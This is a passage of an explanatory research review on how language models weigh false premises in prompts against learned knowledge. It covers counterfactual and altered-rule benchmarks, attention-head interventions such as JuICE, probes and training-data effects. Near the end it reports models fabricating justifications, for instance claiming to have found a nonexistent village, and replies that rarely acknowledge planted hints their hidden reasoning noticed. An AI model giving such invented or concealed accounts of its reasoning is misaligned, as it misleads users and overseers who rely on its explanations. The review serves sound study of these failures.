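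Even the Eiffel Tower question, which asks what country the tower would be in if Paris were an Italian city, depends on a convention. Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower for the 1889 World's Fair, which France held on the centenary of the French Revolution, so if Paris had been Italian, the tower might not exist. "Italy" is the right answer only if the model assumes that as little as possible differs from the real world, which is how most people would understand the question.

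*CausalT5k (2026)*, a set of test questions about causes, allows a third answer, "conditional", for counterfactual questions that the given facts don't settle, such as when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. Yamin's format allows only yes or no, so some of GPT-4o's errors may be reasonable disagreements with the answer key. Fine-tuning doesn't settle this, because the 160 examples could have taught GPT-4o either to use the premise or to answer the way the key expects. Asking people the same questions would help to separate these two possibilities.

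### Small models trained on invented facts

In a second experiment, Yamin and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by training small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on a network of made-up facts. The models had learned no other facts, so every question had one right answer. They learned individual facts and also learned to combine two facts with more than 99% accuracy.

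In everyday terms, a model might know that Anna's boss is Ben and that Ben lives in Oslo, and have to say where Anna's boss lives. The researchers then fine-tuned it on questions with a false premise, in three equal groups:

- If the premise is that Ben lives in Lima, it changes the second step, and the answer is the city it names.
- If the premise is that Anna's boss is Carl, it changes the first step, and the model has to recall where Carl lives.
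- If the premise is about somebody else, the answer is still Oslo.

The models quickly became accurate on questions the premise affected but stayed poor at those it didn't. They first learned to repeat the name in the premise, which is always the right answer when the premise changes the second step. They then learned to combine the premise with what they knew, but not to recognise when it was irrelevant.

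A model trained only on questions with irrelevant premises answered them almost perfectly, so neither the new question format nor general forgetting explains the failure. Including false premises based on a fifth of the facts in the original training worked better. Models trained this way did well on all three kinds of question but learned ordinary facts more slowly.

GPT-4o mostly had trouble with premises that contradicted what it had learned, whereas the small models over-applied whatever was in the prompt. Yamin and colleagues think the difference arises because commercial models are trained to stay factual. They didn't test this, and the two kinds of model differ in many other ways.

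### Arguments with false conclusions

Logic problems also have a single right answer. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not they are true. For example, "All felines are cats, and all cats are Siamese, so all felines are Siamese" is valid even though its premises and conclusion are false.

*Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini, on six sets of logic problems. The models reasoned step by step and were told to use only the premises and ignore whether they were true. They averaged 72% when the conclusion agreed with real-world knowledge and 58% when it contradicted it. The comparison seems to cover only valid arguments, so the gap mainly shows models rejecting valid arguments because the conclusions were unbelievable.

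The gap changed little with the number of reasoning steps, so losing track of a long argument doesn't explain it. It varied more with the form of the argument, from a small gap for simple "if this, then that" arguments to more than 30 points for two forms that involve negation.

The researchers roughly halved the gap, to 7 points, by asking the model whether the conclusion was believable before asking whether it followed. Average accuracy rose by 4 points. Step-by-step reasoning without that question is less reliable. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that written reasoning often justified the believable answer, even when the model was told to ignore plausibility. In one case, the model's reasoning relied on the fact that birds aren't cows. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but here it contained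 the same mistake as the answer.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

A prompt can also change a rule. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took 11 familiar tasks and altered an assumption behind each one. In one task, models added two-digit numbers in base 9, which carries at nine instead of ten, so 34 + 28 is 63 rather than 62. The method of adding is the same in both bases, so a model that has learned the general procedure should be able to use either.

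The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on five of the tasks when it reasoned step by step.

| Task | Altered rule | Usual rule | Altered rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Working out what a program does | Lists numbered from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8% | 53.6% |
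| Completing a set in the card game SET | The rule for numbers reversed | 100% | 61.0% |
| Deciding whether a conclusion follows | Premises rewritten to contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |

Guessing would score 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 did little better than chance with the swapped pieces. It still seemed to understand the altered rules. It named the pieces' new starting squares correctly every time, and when asked for the next number in base 9, it was right 90% of the time.

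GPT-4 did better with altered rules that are common in practice. In bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, it scored 60.2% and 74.0%. It also did much better after seeing worked examples, and 16 of them raised its base-9 score to 88.4%. Wu and colleagues therefore see reasoning and reciting as points on a continuum. They also acknowledge that some altered tasks may be inherently harder. Musicians, for instance, often find a note in an unusual key by first recalling the tune in its usual key, which adds a step.

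A model may score low on an altered task because it has had less practice with the new rule, not because the old rule is interfering. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) kept the normal rules and varied how familiar the positions were. With a moderate amount of reasoning, GPT-5 proposed illegal moves in more than 10% of unfamiliar positions, although it used about five times as much reasoning there as in familiar ones. No premise contradicted what it knew, so unfamiliarity alone can cause errors. One way to distinguish interference from unfamiliarity is to check whether the wrong answers would have been right under the old rule.

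### Reasoning models and altered rules

Training a model to reason doesn't always teach it to work from a premise it knows to be false. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. On problems with contrary-to-fact rules, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the 3-billion-parameter one. An analysis of their written reasoning found that they went back to what they had memorised.

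Some models can reason carefully but don't always do it when they need to. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) examined models trained on the outputs of two others, one that reasons straight through and one that goes back to check its work. On sums such as 6 + 3 = 12 in base 7, the trained models mostly went straight through. Making them check their work, for example by starting their reply with "Okay", improved performance by up to 60%, but it also made them worse at simple factual questions.

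Some stronger models handled altered rules well when the task was easy. In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) described football shootouts with five shots per team and asked models which team won. In one version, a team scored by missing the net, and in another, the team with the fewest points won. All the versions needed the same simple counting. DeepSeek-R1 and Nemotron Ultra, the two reasoning models tested, scored 100% under every set of rules, as did Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers classed as a non-reasoning model. Gemma 2 27B fell from 81% under the ordinary rules to 48% when teams scored by missing.

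Adding three worked examples lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 81.8%, whereas examples had raised it for base-9 addition. Albright and colleagues can't explain the drop, but the comparison seems uneven. They drew the examples and the final question from the half of the prompts on which models had done worst, while the test without examples used all the prompts. Accuracy also fell under the ordinary rules, so the drop isn't specific to altered rules.

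The football prompts state every rule, so a model needs almost nothing from memory except how to count. They test whether it can set aside the usual rules, but not whether it can also keep using other facts it has learned, which the Eiffel Tower question requires.

### Open "what if" questions

Most real "what if" questions have many acceptable answers. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, collected 220 of these questions from sources such as Quora and a forum on alternative history, including what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. Because more than one conclusion could be acceptable, the researchers scored each answer's reasoning instead.

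GPT-5.4 grades each answer in two parts, each worth half of the score. The first is the share of the answer's causal links that GPT-5.4 finds clearly supported by the answer's own text. The second is how well the answer meets a list of requirements for that question, including staying within the premise. GPT-5.5 scored highest with 64.6, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 56.3.

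An answer can lose points for leaving out a mechanism or being too confident, so a score of 64.6 doesn't mean that about a third of the answers were wrong. The judge also comes from the same developer as GPT-5.5, the top-scoring model, which may have helped that model.

Wang and colleagues list "premise drift", in which an answer slips back into assumptions about the real world, among the faults they found in these models. Asked about a world without smartphones, a model could reasonably predict that laptops and pagers would have lasted longer, or that people would have made firmer plans before leaving home. If it then described people ordering taxis through a phone app, it would have drifted from the premise.

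## What happens inside the model

The experiments so far examine what a model writes. Researchers can also record the numbers a model computes while producing its answer, or change some of them and see whether the answer changes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) stresses the difference between these two kinds of evidence. A recording can show that part of a model is active whenever the model gives its stored answer, but only an intervention can show that this part helps produce the answer.

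### Layers, heads and the running state

Take the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland?" The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Researchers call these lists the residual stream, and they act as the model's running internal state. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, for example from "Poland" to the last word. It also contains a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately and can supply stored facts. Both add their results to the state:

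new state = old state + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward block

After the last layer, the model compares the state at the final position with a direction for each token in its vocabulary. The better the match, the higher the token's score and the more likely the model is to write it next. Because the state is a sum of contributions from the model's components, researchers can estimate how much one head raises the score of "Warsaw" relative to "London". For example, *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a head that carries a country's name to the final position and can convert it into the name of the capital.

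### How both answers reach the final position

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, switched off parts of two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, to trace how they handle such a conflict. They used the same kind of prompt, such as one that falsely gives Rome as the capital of France. Switching off early feed-forward blocks changed the answer's probability a lot, while switching off late ones had little effect. In the middle and late layers, the attention heads had the most effect.

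The researchers then stopped the final position from reading particular words. Information about the question arrived there first, and the candidate answers followed in later layers. Blocking "Rome" in the false sentence made "Paris" more likely, as expected, but blocking "France" made "Paris" less likely. The false sentence therefore contributed to both answers, because the model copied "Rome" from it and also used its mention of France to recall Paris. The timing seems to be general, since in all the model families that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, the two answers separate clearly only in the second half of the network.

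When the prompt contained a true sentence as well as the false one, GPT-2 XL gave the real capital 97.6% of the time. It copied the capital from the true sentence and no longer recalled it from the country's name. A model that tends to give the familiar answer when two passages disagree may therefore also be copying, and its stored knowledge may affect only which passage it copies from.

### Memory heads and context heads

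Yu and colleagues had already looked for single heads that could decide between the two answers. Among the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B, they found one that consistently favoured the real capital. When they multiplied its output by a negative number, the share of answers giving the false capital rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share giving the real one fell from 43% to 4%. The head can therefore change the answer. But a negative multiplier reverses the head's effect instead of just removing it, so the result doesn't show that the head decides the answer when its output is unchanged.

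Getting the model to give the real capital was harder, and strengthening the same head raised the share of those answers only to 50%. The head also promoted place names in general. The method failed on a broader set of facts, such as which company developed a computer chip. On these, it lowered the shares of both learned answers and answers stated in the prompt, and it produced more invalid ones. The researchers conclude that the head handles geography rather than truth.

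Jin and colleagues extended the idea to groups of heads in eight models. They distinguish memory heads, which promote the stored answer, from context heads, which promote the stated answer. To find them, they replaced the false capital in the prompt with a placeholder, then measured how the change in each head's output affected the gap between the two answers. Switching off the context heads raised the average share of stored answers about capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%. Switching off the memory heads raised the average share of stated answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

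Attention heads chosen using questions about capital cities also worked on other facts, though less well. On questions about countries, GPT-2 XL's share of stored answers rose only from 37.2% to 50.9%. The researchers didn't test what else the models lost along with these heads.

*Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) also found that a few heads contributed most to the contest between the two answers. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced its main results in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, but found that heads were much less specialised in the larger Llama 3.1 8B. It is also unclear what memory heads do. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) raises the possibility that they suppress all copying from the prompt, in which case they would work against true statements as well as false ones.

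### Heads that change roles

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested whether heads keep their roles when the prompt changes. They gave Gemma-2B the same false capital either in a single sentence or in a short, fluent passage, such as one describing Beijing as the heart of France. The table shows how switching off each of four heads changed the probability of the two answers, in percentage points.

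| Head switched off | Single sentence: stated answer | Single sentence: stored answer | Passage: stated answer | Passage: stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +18 | −3 | +4 | −3 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +16 | −4 | +8 | −4 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +13 | −8 | −17 | +9 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +11 | −3 | −13 | +7 |

All four heads suppressed the stated answer with the single sentence, but the last two supported it with the passage. (Li and colleagues call the four "context heads", but under Jin's definition they would be memory heads in the single-sentence test.) The roles change because a head's effect depends on the state it receives from earlier layers, which in turn depends on the prompt. Removing a layer's attention block favoured the stored answer in all three conditions (the sentence, the passage and no conflict) for only six of Gemma's 26 layers.

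Interventions on attention heads can also weaken each other's effects. With the false passage in the prompt, the model gave the real capital a probability of 0.03. Switching off the head with the largest individual effect raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24. Switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14, although switching off each of the ten alone had raised the probability.

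Li and colleagues explain this with a simplified model that has one head in each of two layers. The head in the first layer marks which word came after an earlier mention of the cue, as "London" came after "the capital of Poland is". The head in the second layer can then do two jobs. It can attend to the marked word and copy it, or attend to the subject and recall the stored fact. Suppose C₁ and C₂ are how strongly it attends to the marked word and the subject, and C₃ and C₄ are how strongly it then promotes the answer from each. The model gives the stored answer if

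e^C₁ × C₃ < e^C₂ × C₄

and otherwise copies. For example, if C₁ = 2, C₂ = 1, C₃ = 1 and C₄ = 2, copying scores 7.4 and recall scores 5.4, so the model writes "London".

Since both heads contribute to copying, a researcher would classify both as context heads and might remove them together. But without the first head's mark, the second head recalls the stored fact instead of copying. Removing both therefore also removes the head that would have produced "Warsaw". Ordinary training tends to produce such double-purpose heads, at least in this simplified setting.

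### Running the model twice

Li and colleagues designed an intervention called JuICE, for "Just Run Twice", to avoid this problem. It first scores heads on four examples that cover the different kinds of conflict, and drops any head that works in the wrong direction on any kind. It keeps the best five heads for small models and the best ten for larger ones. The model then processes the prompt once without changes, and JuICE saves these heads' outputs. On a second run, JuICE adds scaled copies of the saved outputs to the same heads. Because the saved outputs come from the unchanged run, changing one head doesn't distort the correction for the next.

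The table shows how often two models gave the true answer, averaged over six kinds of fact. The researchers chose the heads using only questions about capitals.

| Model and method | No conflict | One false sentence | False passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, unchanged | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to use memory | 78.1% | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| Jin's head removal | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
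| JuICE with one run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| JuICE with two runs | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama2-7B, unchanged | 82.5% | 25.9% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to use memory | 82.5% | 55.0% | 19.8% |
| Jin's head removal | 80.6% | 82.0% | 54.5% |
| JuICE with one run | 80.2% | 74.4% | 71.1% |
| JuICE with two runs | 82.2% | 82.5% | 83.0% |

The false passages had reduced both models to 0.2%, but the intervention restored them to about their level without a conflict. This is strong evidence that a model can still produce its stored answer after a fluent passage has almost completely displaced it. However, the passages came from templates, and the researchers needed another set of examples to choose how strongly to scale each head.

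JuICE can also push models to follow the prompt. On five tests that required this, it raised Llama2-7B's average from 34.9% to 66.6%. The gain was smaller on passages with swapped answers, where Llama3-8B rose from 18.5% to 35.3%. *Where Knowledge Collides* applied the same method to facts that a model had learned in two contradictory versions. On synthetic biographies, the method steered models to the intended version between 83.9% and 99.4% of the time.

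### Detecting a conflict before the answer appears

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal states, like the one Gekhman and colleagues used to find stored facts. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) gave Llama3-8B questions with passages that either supported or contradicted its stored answer. They recorded the state at the final position, just before the model began its answer, and trained probes to identify which kind of passage the prompt contained.

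Probes for detecting the conflict did no better than guessing in the early layers. Their accuracy began to rise around layer 8 and peaked at about 90% at layer 14. Other probes, which predicted whether the model would give the answer it had learned or the one in the prompt, did best at layer 16. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model first detects the conflict and then chooses a source.

This evidence is correlational. As *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) explains, a successful linear probe shows that a direction in the internal state separates the classes. The model may not use that direction. The main results also come from passages whose original answer was swapped for a new one, so the probes may partly have detected leftover details that clashed with the new answer. A model could notice that clash without having stored the original answer.

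A follow-up, *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024), went from observing the model's internal state to editing it. It broke the state into many simpler features, then added those linked to one source of knowledge and removed those linked to the other. This steered models towards either the prompt or their learned knowledge, more accurately than the other editing methods it tested. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) used a probe to find retrieved statements that conflict with the model's knowledge, then marked them in the prompt.

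### A single direction that selects the source

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for one internal setting that determines whether a model answers from the prompt or from what it has learned. Each of their prompts made a false claim, such as that the capital of France is London, and told the model either to use only the context or to ignore it. The model got credit only if it followed both instructions, answering London in the first case and Paris in the second. After fine-tuning on such prompts, Llama-3.1-8B did so 95% of the time.

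The researchers ran the model on both versions of a prompt and copied the attention output of some layers from one run into the other. Copying layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. The stated answer only became likely after layer 24, so these earlier layers seem to carry the choice between the prompt and what the model has learned, rather than the answer.

They then searched the state at layer 16 for a single direction that encodes the choice between the context and stored knowledge. To steer the model, they replaced the part of the state along that direction with a fixed amount, 6 for the context or −6 for stored knowledge. If the state had only two numbers and the direction ran along the first, steering toward stored knowledge would turn (2, 5) into (−6, 5).

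The fine-tuned model still answered 83% of pairs correctly when the instruction was deleted from the prompt and the direction was set by hand. The same direction worked in the ordinary chat model, which scored 73% without fine-tuning on the task, so fine-tuning probably didn't create it. Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B have similar directions. Besides this evidence from intervention, there was a correlation of 0.908 between how well a version of the model did the task and how far apart the two instructions moved its state along the direction.

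The direction worked best when the model could copy the answer from the prompt. It helped less when, for example, the prompt included the false claim that 5 + 1 = 8 and the model had to compute (5 + 1)/2, which requires combining that claim with arithmetic the model has learned. The experiment doesn't show what sets the direction when the prompt contains no instruction, as in most conflict studies.

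### Does a false claim erase the stored answer?

A false claim in the prompt doesn't change a model's weights, but it might remove the stored answer from the running state. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites earlier work that found both the stored answer and the prompt's answer in the state, even when the model wrote only one. In *Simulated Adoption*, Zhang and Lin (2026) studied how the state shifts when a model repeats the false claim.

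Researchers gave three models exam questions together with claims supporting a wrong answer. They kept only the cases in which the model answered correctly without the claim and switched to the wrong answer with it. They then tested two explanations for why the right answer's score fell when the claim was added. The first, which they call dilution, is that the claim adds so much to the model's internal state that the right answer's share of it shrinks. Llama-3.1-8B's state grew by about 2%, but the states of Qwen-3-4B and GLM-4-9B shrank slightly.

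The other explanation concerns the direction of the change. The researchers measured the cosine between the change and the right answer's direction, which would be −1 if the claim pushed directly against that answer and 0 if the two directions were perpendicular. The averages were −0.115 for Qwen, −0.060 for Llama and −0.146 for GLM. Zhang and Lin conclude that the claim bypasses the right answer without cancelling it, and that the model therefore only simulates adopting the claim.

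The measurements support this less firmly than they seem to. Llama's state has 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero. Llama's cosine of −0.060 is several times further from zero, so the claim did push weakly against the right answer. In Qwen and GLM, a push against the right answer must account for the entire drop in score, because a purely sideways change can lower the score only by lengthening the state, and their states didn't lengthen.

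Zhang and Lin also report that the cosine explained 90% of the variation in the size of the drop in Qwen and 87% in GLM. But a model computes the score from the match between its state and the answer's direction, so the close relationship is partly due to arithmetic. Their evidence is correlational, and it can't show why a model gives in or resists because they left out the cases in which a model kept its answer. The recovery from 0.2% under JuICE is better evidence that the model can still retrieve the stored answer.

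### What written reasoning reveals

Most users can't inspect a model's internals, but they can read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested how much this reasoning reveals about the choice between sources. The study gave eight models 200 PopQA questions, half about very popular subjects and half about obscure ones. The eight include Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash twice each, with and without extended reasoning. Each model had to reason step by step, rate its confidence from 1 to 5 and then answer.

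For each obscure question, the main comparison used two kinds of prompt from an earlier study by Jeripity Venkata. One contradicted the model after it had answered, and the other told it to use its own knowledge. In 71 cases, the same model followed the false claim under one prompt and rejected it under the other. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", then scored how similar the two pieces of reasoning were. The average similarity was 0.784 for pairs with opposite answers and 0.817 for pairs with the same answer. Texts about unrelated questions scored 0.140.

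In one case, the false claim was that Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer, was a politician. Claude accepted this under one prompt and rejected it under the other. Both times, it wrote that Seki had discovered comets, including Ikeya-Seki in 1965, and that he taught or played the guitar, and it rated its confidence as 4. But when it accepted the claim, it suggested that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician, and when it rejected the claim, it wrote that this didn't match what it knew.

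Most of the reasoning is therefore a list of what the model knows about the subject, which reveals little about why it chose one answer. The reasoning may still be true, since a careful person would also list the same facts under both prompts and then weigh the document differently. The similarity score mainly reflects what a text is about, so adding a "not" to the last sentence would barely change it. The phrases that Jeripity Venkata removed are the ones that would identify which source the model had relied on.

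The 71 pairs are also too few to compare models reliably, as DeepSeek R1 contributed only three. GPT-4o, with 12 pairs, was the only model whose reasoning differed clearly when its answer changed. Its reasoning included specific facts under one prompt and stated a lack of knowledge under the other.

Some models reason in a separate text before they write the reply, and this text may reveal more than the reply does. In 23 pairs with opposite answers, the separate reasoning had a similarity of 0.709, against 0.787 for the reasoning in the reply, though Gemini accounted for most of the difference. *Lie to Me* (2026) found a much larger gap when it planted hints in prompts. Models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their separate reasoning texts, compared with 28.6% of their replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. The study counted acknowledgements by keyword matching,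 which is a rough method.

Jeripity Venkata recommends paying more attention to a model's stated confidence than to its argument. On obscure subjects, models that rated their confidence lower were more likely to follow the false claim. But the correlation between confidence and having known the fact was only 0.134, so confidence explained about 2% of the variation. Gemini rated its confidence 5 out of 5 in 91% of its replies, and Claude often followed documents while reporting high confidence, even after the prompt had told it to rely on its own knowledge.

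Models can also invent the reasons they give. When a prompt falsely placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama 4 Maverick wrote that it had found a village of that name in Douglas County, Nebraska, but no such village exists. About 9% of the Llama replies that adopted a false claim presented it as something the model knew independently, after a correction for errors in the automatic count. A user can test more directly whether a document caused an answer by asking the question again without the document.

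## How training sets the balance

The internal direction that Minder and colleagues found also worked in an ordinary chat model, so earlier training must have produced it. To learn which features of training matter, researchers have to change the training and compare the results. That is expensive with a full-sized model, so they mostly train very small models from scratch or fine-tune existing models with around 7 billion parameters.

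### Three flaws that teach a model when to trust its context

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, trained small transformers on the biographies of 50,000 invented people. Each person had a birth date, a birth city, a university and a subject of study. Every 100 training steps, the researchers ran three tests:

- The model had to recall a fact about someone from the training text, with no biography in the prompt.
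- It had to answer about someone who wasn't in the training text, using a biography in the prompt that sat among two others.
- It saw a biography of someone from the training text in which random values had replaced the real ones, and the researchers recorded which answer it gave.

The training text needed three features for the models to use both the prompt and their learned knowledge well, and to choose between them by how well they had learned the fact. Developers usually treat all three as defects: information repeated within a document, occasional contradictions within a document, and some people appearing far more often than others.

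Repetition within training documents affects whether a language model learns to read facts from a prompt. When a document first mentions someone's birth city, the model can only predict the city from memory, but at a second mention it can copy. Models trained on documents that described each person once learned to recall facts but not to read them from a prompt. Other models trained on documents with two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in shuffled order, so copying worked only if the model matched the fact to the right person. These models learned to read facts from a prompt first and to recall them later. When the prompt contradicted a learned fact, they consistently gave the prompt's answer, even though without the prompt they gave the learned value an average probability of 0.998.

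That was a sensible habit to learn from text in which the earlier paragraph was always right. The researchers next changed 1%, 5% or 10% of the facts in the earlier paragraph and left the later one correct. Even at 1%, the models' preference moved from the prompt to the stored answer as training went on, and by the end of that run the average probability of the stored answer was 0.997. Copying the earlier paragraph was right only 99% of the time, so a model that remembered a fact more reliably than that made fewer mistakes by ignoring the paragraph. By Bayes' rule, too, the more accurate source should be preferred in the simple case where memory and text both spread their errors evenly over the same wrong answers.

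However, the errors had a side effect. Once a model had memorised everybody in the training text, reading no longer helped it, and the skill decayed. At the end of training with 1% errors, it answered only 31.5% of questions about new people whose biographies were in the prompt. Its attention had moved from the relevant fact to the person's name, even for people it had never learned anything about.

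Making some people appear much more often than others in training prevented most of this decay. The researchers made the second most common person appear half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. The most common 5% of people then account for about 74% of all mentions and the least common 5% for about 0.5%. The model never learns the rare people well, so reading the prompt continues to help. The table shows how often the models used the prompt to answer correctly about new people.

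| Facts changed in the earlier paragraph | Everyone equally common | Some people far more common |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

With 1% errors and the uneven distribution, the models came to favor stored answers over the prompt for the most common 5% of people, but kept following the prompt for the rarest 5%. For rare people, they sometimes followed the prompt even when they could recall the right answer without it. With the uneven distribution but no errors, the models mostly followed the prompt, however confident they were.

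Because the researchers changed one feature at a time, their experiments are much better evidence about causes than a comparison of finished models. The amounts also matter. The lowest error rate they tried, 1%, was the best, so the ideal rate may be lower still. Reading decayed under a milder skew, and the models never learned to recall under a much stronger one.

The design also simplifies what a model has to learn. Kim and colleagues varied how well the models knew a fact and how reliable the text was, but every document in a given training run was equally reliable. The models could therefore learn one general level of trust in the prompt, but not that some kinds of document deserve more trust than others.

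### The same sequence in real pretraining

The developers of Pythia published copies of their models from many points during pretraining, so Kim and colleagues could run similar tests on them with real capitals and 100 invented countries. As in the small models, the Pythia models learned to read from the prompt before they could reliably recall facts, and in a conflict they first preferred the prompt and later moved towards the stored answer, with the largest models moving furthest. OLMo-7B, another model with published checkpoints, showed a similar pattern. This fits the explanation from the small models but doesn't confirm it, since nobody altered the text that Pythia learned from.

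The size of the preference also depends heavily on the test. Pythia-6.9B gave the real capital 86.8% of the time in this study, but only 34% in the one by Fouilhé and colleagues, which used differently worded prompts.

The researchers then fine-tuned two base models on Tulu, a public collection of instructions and replies, and repeated the conflict test.

| Model | Stored answer, before | Stated answer, before | Stored answer, after | Stated answer, after |
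|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 86.8% | 5.3% | 18.3% | 77.7% |
| OLMo-7B | 55.1% | 38.9% | 21.4% | 71.6% |

So a short stage of further training reversed the preference that pretraining had produced. In the small models, the direction of the change depended on whether the further training data contained errors. A model pretrained with 1% errors relied less on stored answers after another 500 steps on error-free biographies of 1,000 people. A model pretrained without errors relied more on stored answers after training on data with errors, especially where it was confident. Differences in post-training data may therefore help explain why post-training lowered the share of stored answers in Qwen3 and raised it in Ministral-3 Instruct.

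### Reliance on context rises, then falls

Comparing a model only before and after instruction tuning misses anything that happens in between. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tested models every 50 steps while fine-tuning Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on three instruction collections: Tulu, UltraChat and Alpaca. They used three main kinds of conflict: biographies of real people with altered details, invented passages about world facts (in one, an earthquake moves Afghanistan's capital from Kabul to Herat), and the memo trap from the Inverse Scaling Prize.

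When the researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7B on Tulu, the model followed the context more often at first and then less often. The rate rose from 40% to almost 90% on the world facts and from 40% to 70% on the memo trap before declining on both. In their summary figure for the model, it rose from 30% to 60% and then dropped to about 35%. They call this pattern context-parametric inversion. It is consistent with the before-and-after results for Pythia and OLMo, because Llama2-7B also ended slightly above where it started.

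Ordinary overfitting is an unlikely cause of the decline, because the peak often came well before the model had seen all the training examples once, and average scores on standard tests of maths, general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension kept improving long after it. Telling the model to answer only from the context didn't prevent the decline.

The researchers tested several explanations, mainly by fine-tuning Llama2-7B on altered versions of Alpaca:

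- The model might have learned more facts that contradicted the test passages. They removed the 5% of examples that mentioned countries or capitals, but following of false capitals still declined.
- There might have been too few examples with any context. They kept only the roughly 30% that had one, and it still declined. It also declined on SQuAD, a reading comprehension set in which the passage always contains the answer word for word.
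- Some of the contexts might have been unnecessary. They removed the 25% of examples whose replies the model could predict best without the context, and the decline almost disappeared, both on Alpaca and on SQuAD.

An overview of Lionel Messi's career is unnecessary context for a question about which country he plays for if the model already knows the answer. Training on this example doesn't teach the model to read from the context. The context can also become unnecessary partway through a reply. If the task is to list a given country's five top scorers, then after the first name the model can work out the country from the reply.

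### Why unnecessary contexts do harm

Goyal and colleagues explain the rise and fall with a one-layer model that reads three words, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital", and has to answer "Bangkok". Each word adds to the scores of the possible answers in proportion to the attention it receives:

answer scores = a(context) × v(context) + a(subject) × v(subject) + a(relation) × v(relation)

Here a is a word's share of the attention and v is how strongly the word promotes each answer. Suppose "Bangkok" in the context promotes the answer "Bangkok" by 2, and "Thailand", which the model learned about in pretraining, promotes it by 4. Ignoring the relation word, equal attention gives a score of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. Moving a fifth of the total attention from "Bangkok" to "Thailand" raises the score to 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.4, so training on this example pushes attention towards the subject.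 If the subject is instead a person the model knows nothing about, it promotes no particular answer. The same move then lowers the score from 1 to 0.6, so training pushes attention towards the context.

Early in fine-tuning, the model does badly on examples that need their context, so these dominate the updates and attention to the context grows. Once the model handles them well, they change it little, and the remaining improvement comes from examples it can answer from memory. Suppose the prompt names Chiang Mai as the capital of Thailand. When attention to the context peaks at 80%, Chiang Mai scores 1.6 and Bangkok 0.8. If attention later splits equally between context and memory, Chiang Mai scores 1 and Bangkok 2, and the model returns to its stored answer.

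The proof shows that the mechanism is possible, but it covers only the first two training steps, at a suitably chosen learning rate, and assumes that at least half of the examples need their context. The evidence that the mechanism operates in real models comes mostly from removing the unnecessary contexts. This evidence is imperfect because the model trained on what remained also did worse on standard tests. In Llama2-7B, average attention to the context rose and then fell during fine-tuning, but the researchers don't claim that this caused the change in behaviour.

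### How many instruction examples need their context

If unnecessary contexts cause the decline, it matters how common they are. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) estimated this in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*. For each word of a reply, they measured the share of a small model's attention that went to the user's text, using the attention head that gave that text the most weight. They counted an example as dependent on its context if the average share over the reply exceeded 0.6. By this measure, only 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, depended on their context, compared with 18% in the UltraChat collection and 23% in WizardLM.

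These percentages depend heavily on the cut-off, with WizardLM's falling from 34% at 0.5 to 6% at 0.8. The text a model attends to may also differ from the text its answer depends on. Still, context-dependent examples were in the minority at every cut-off. They are probably even rarer for a larger model, because a model that has learned more can answer more of the examples from memory.

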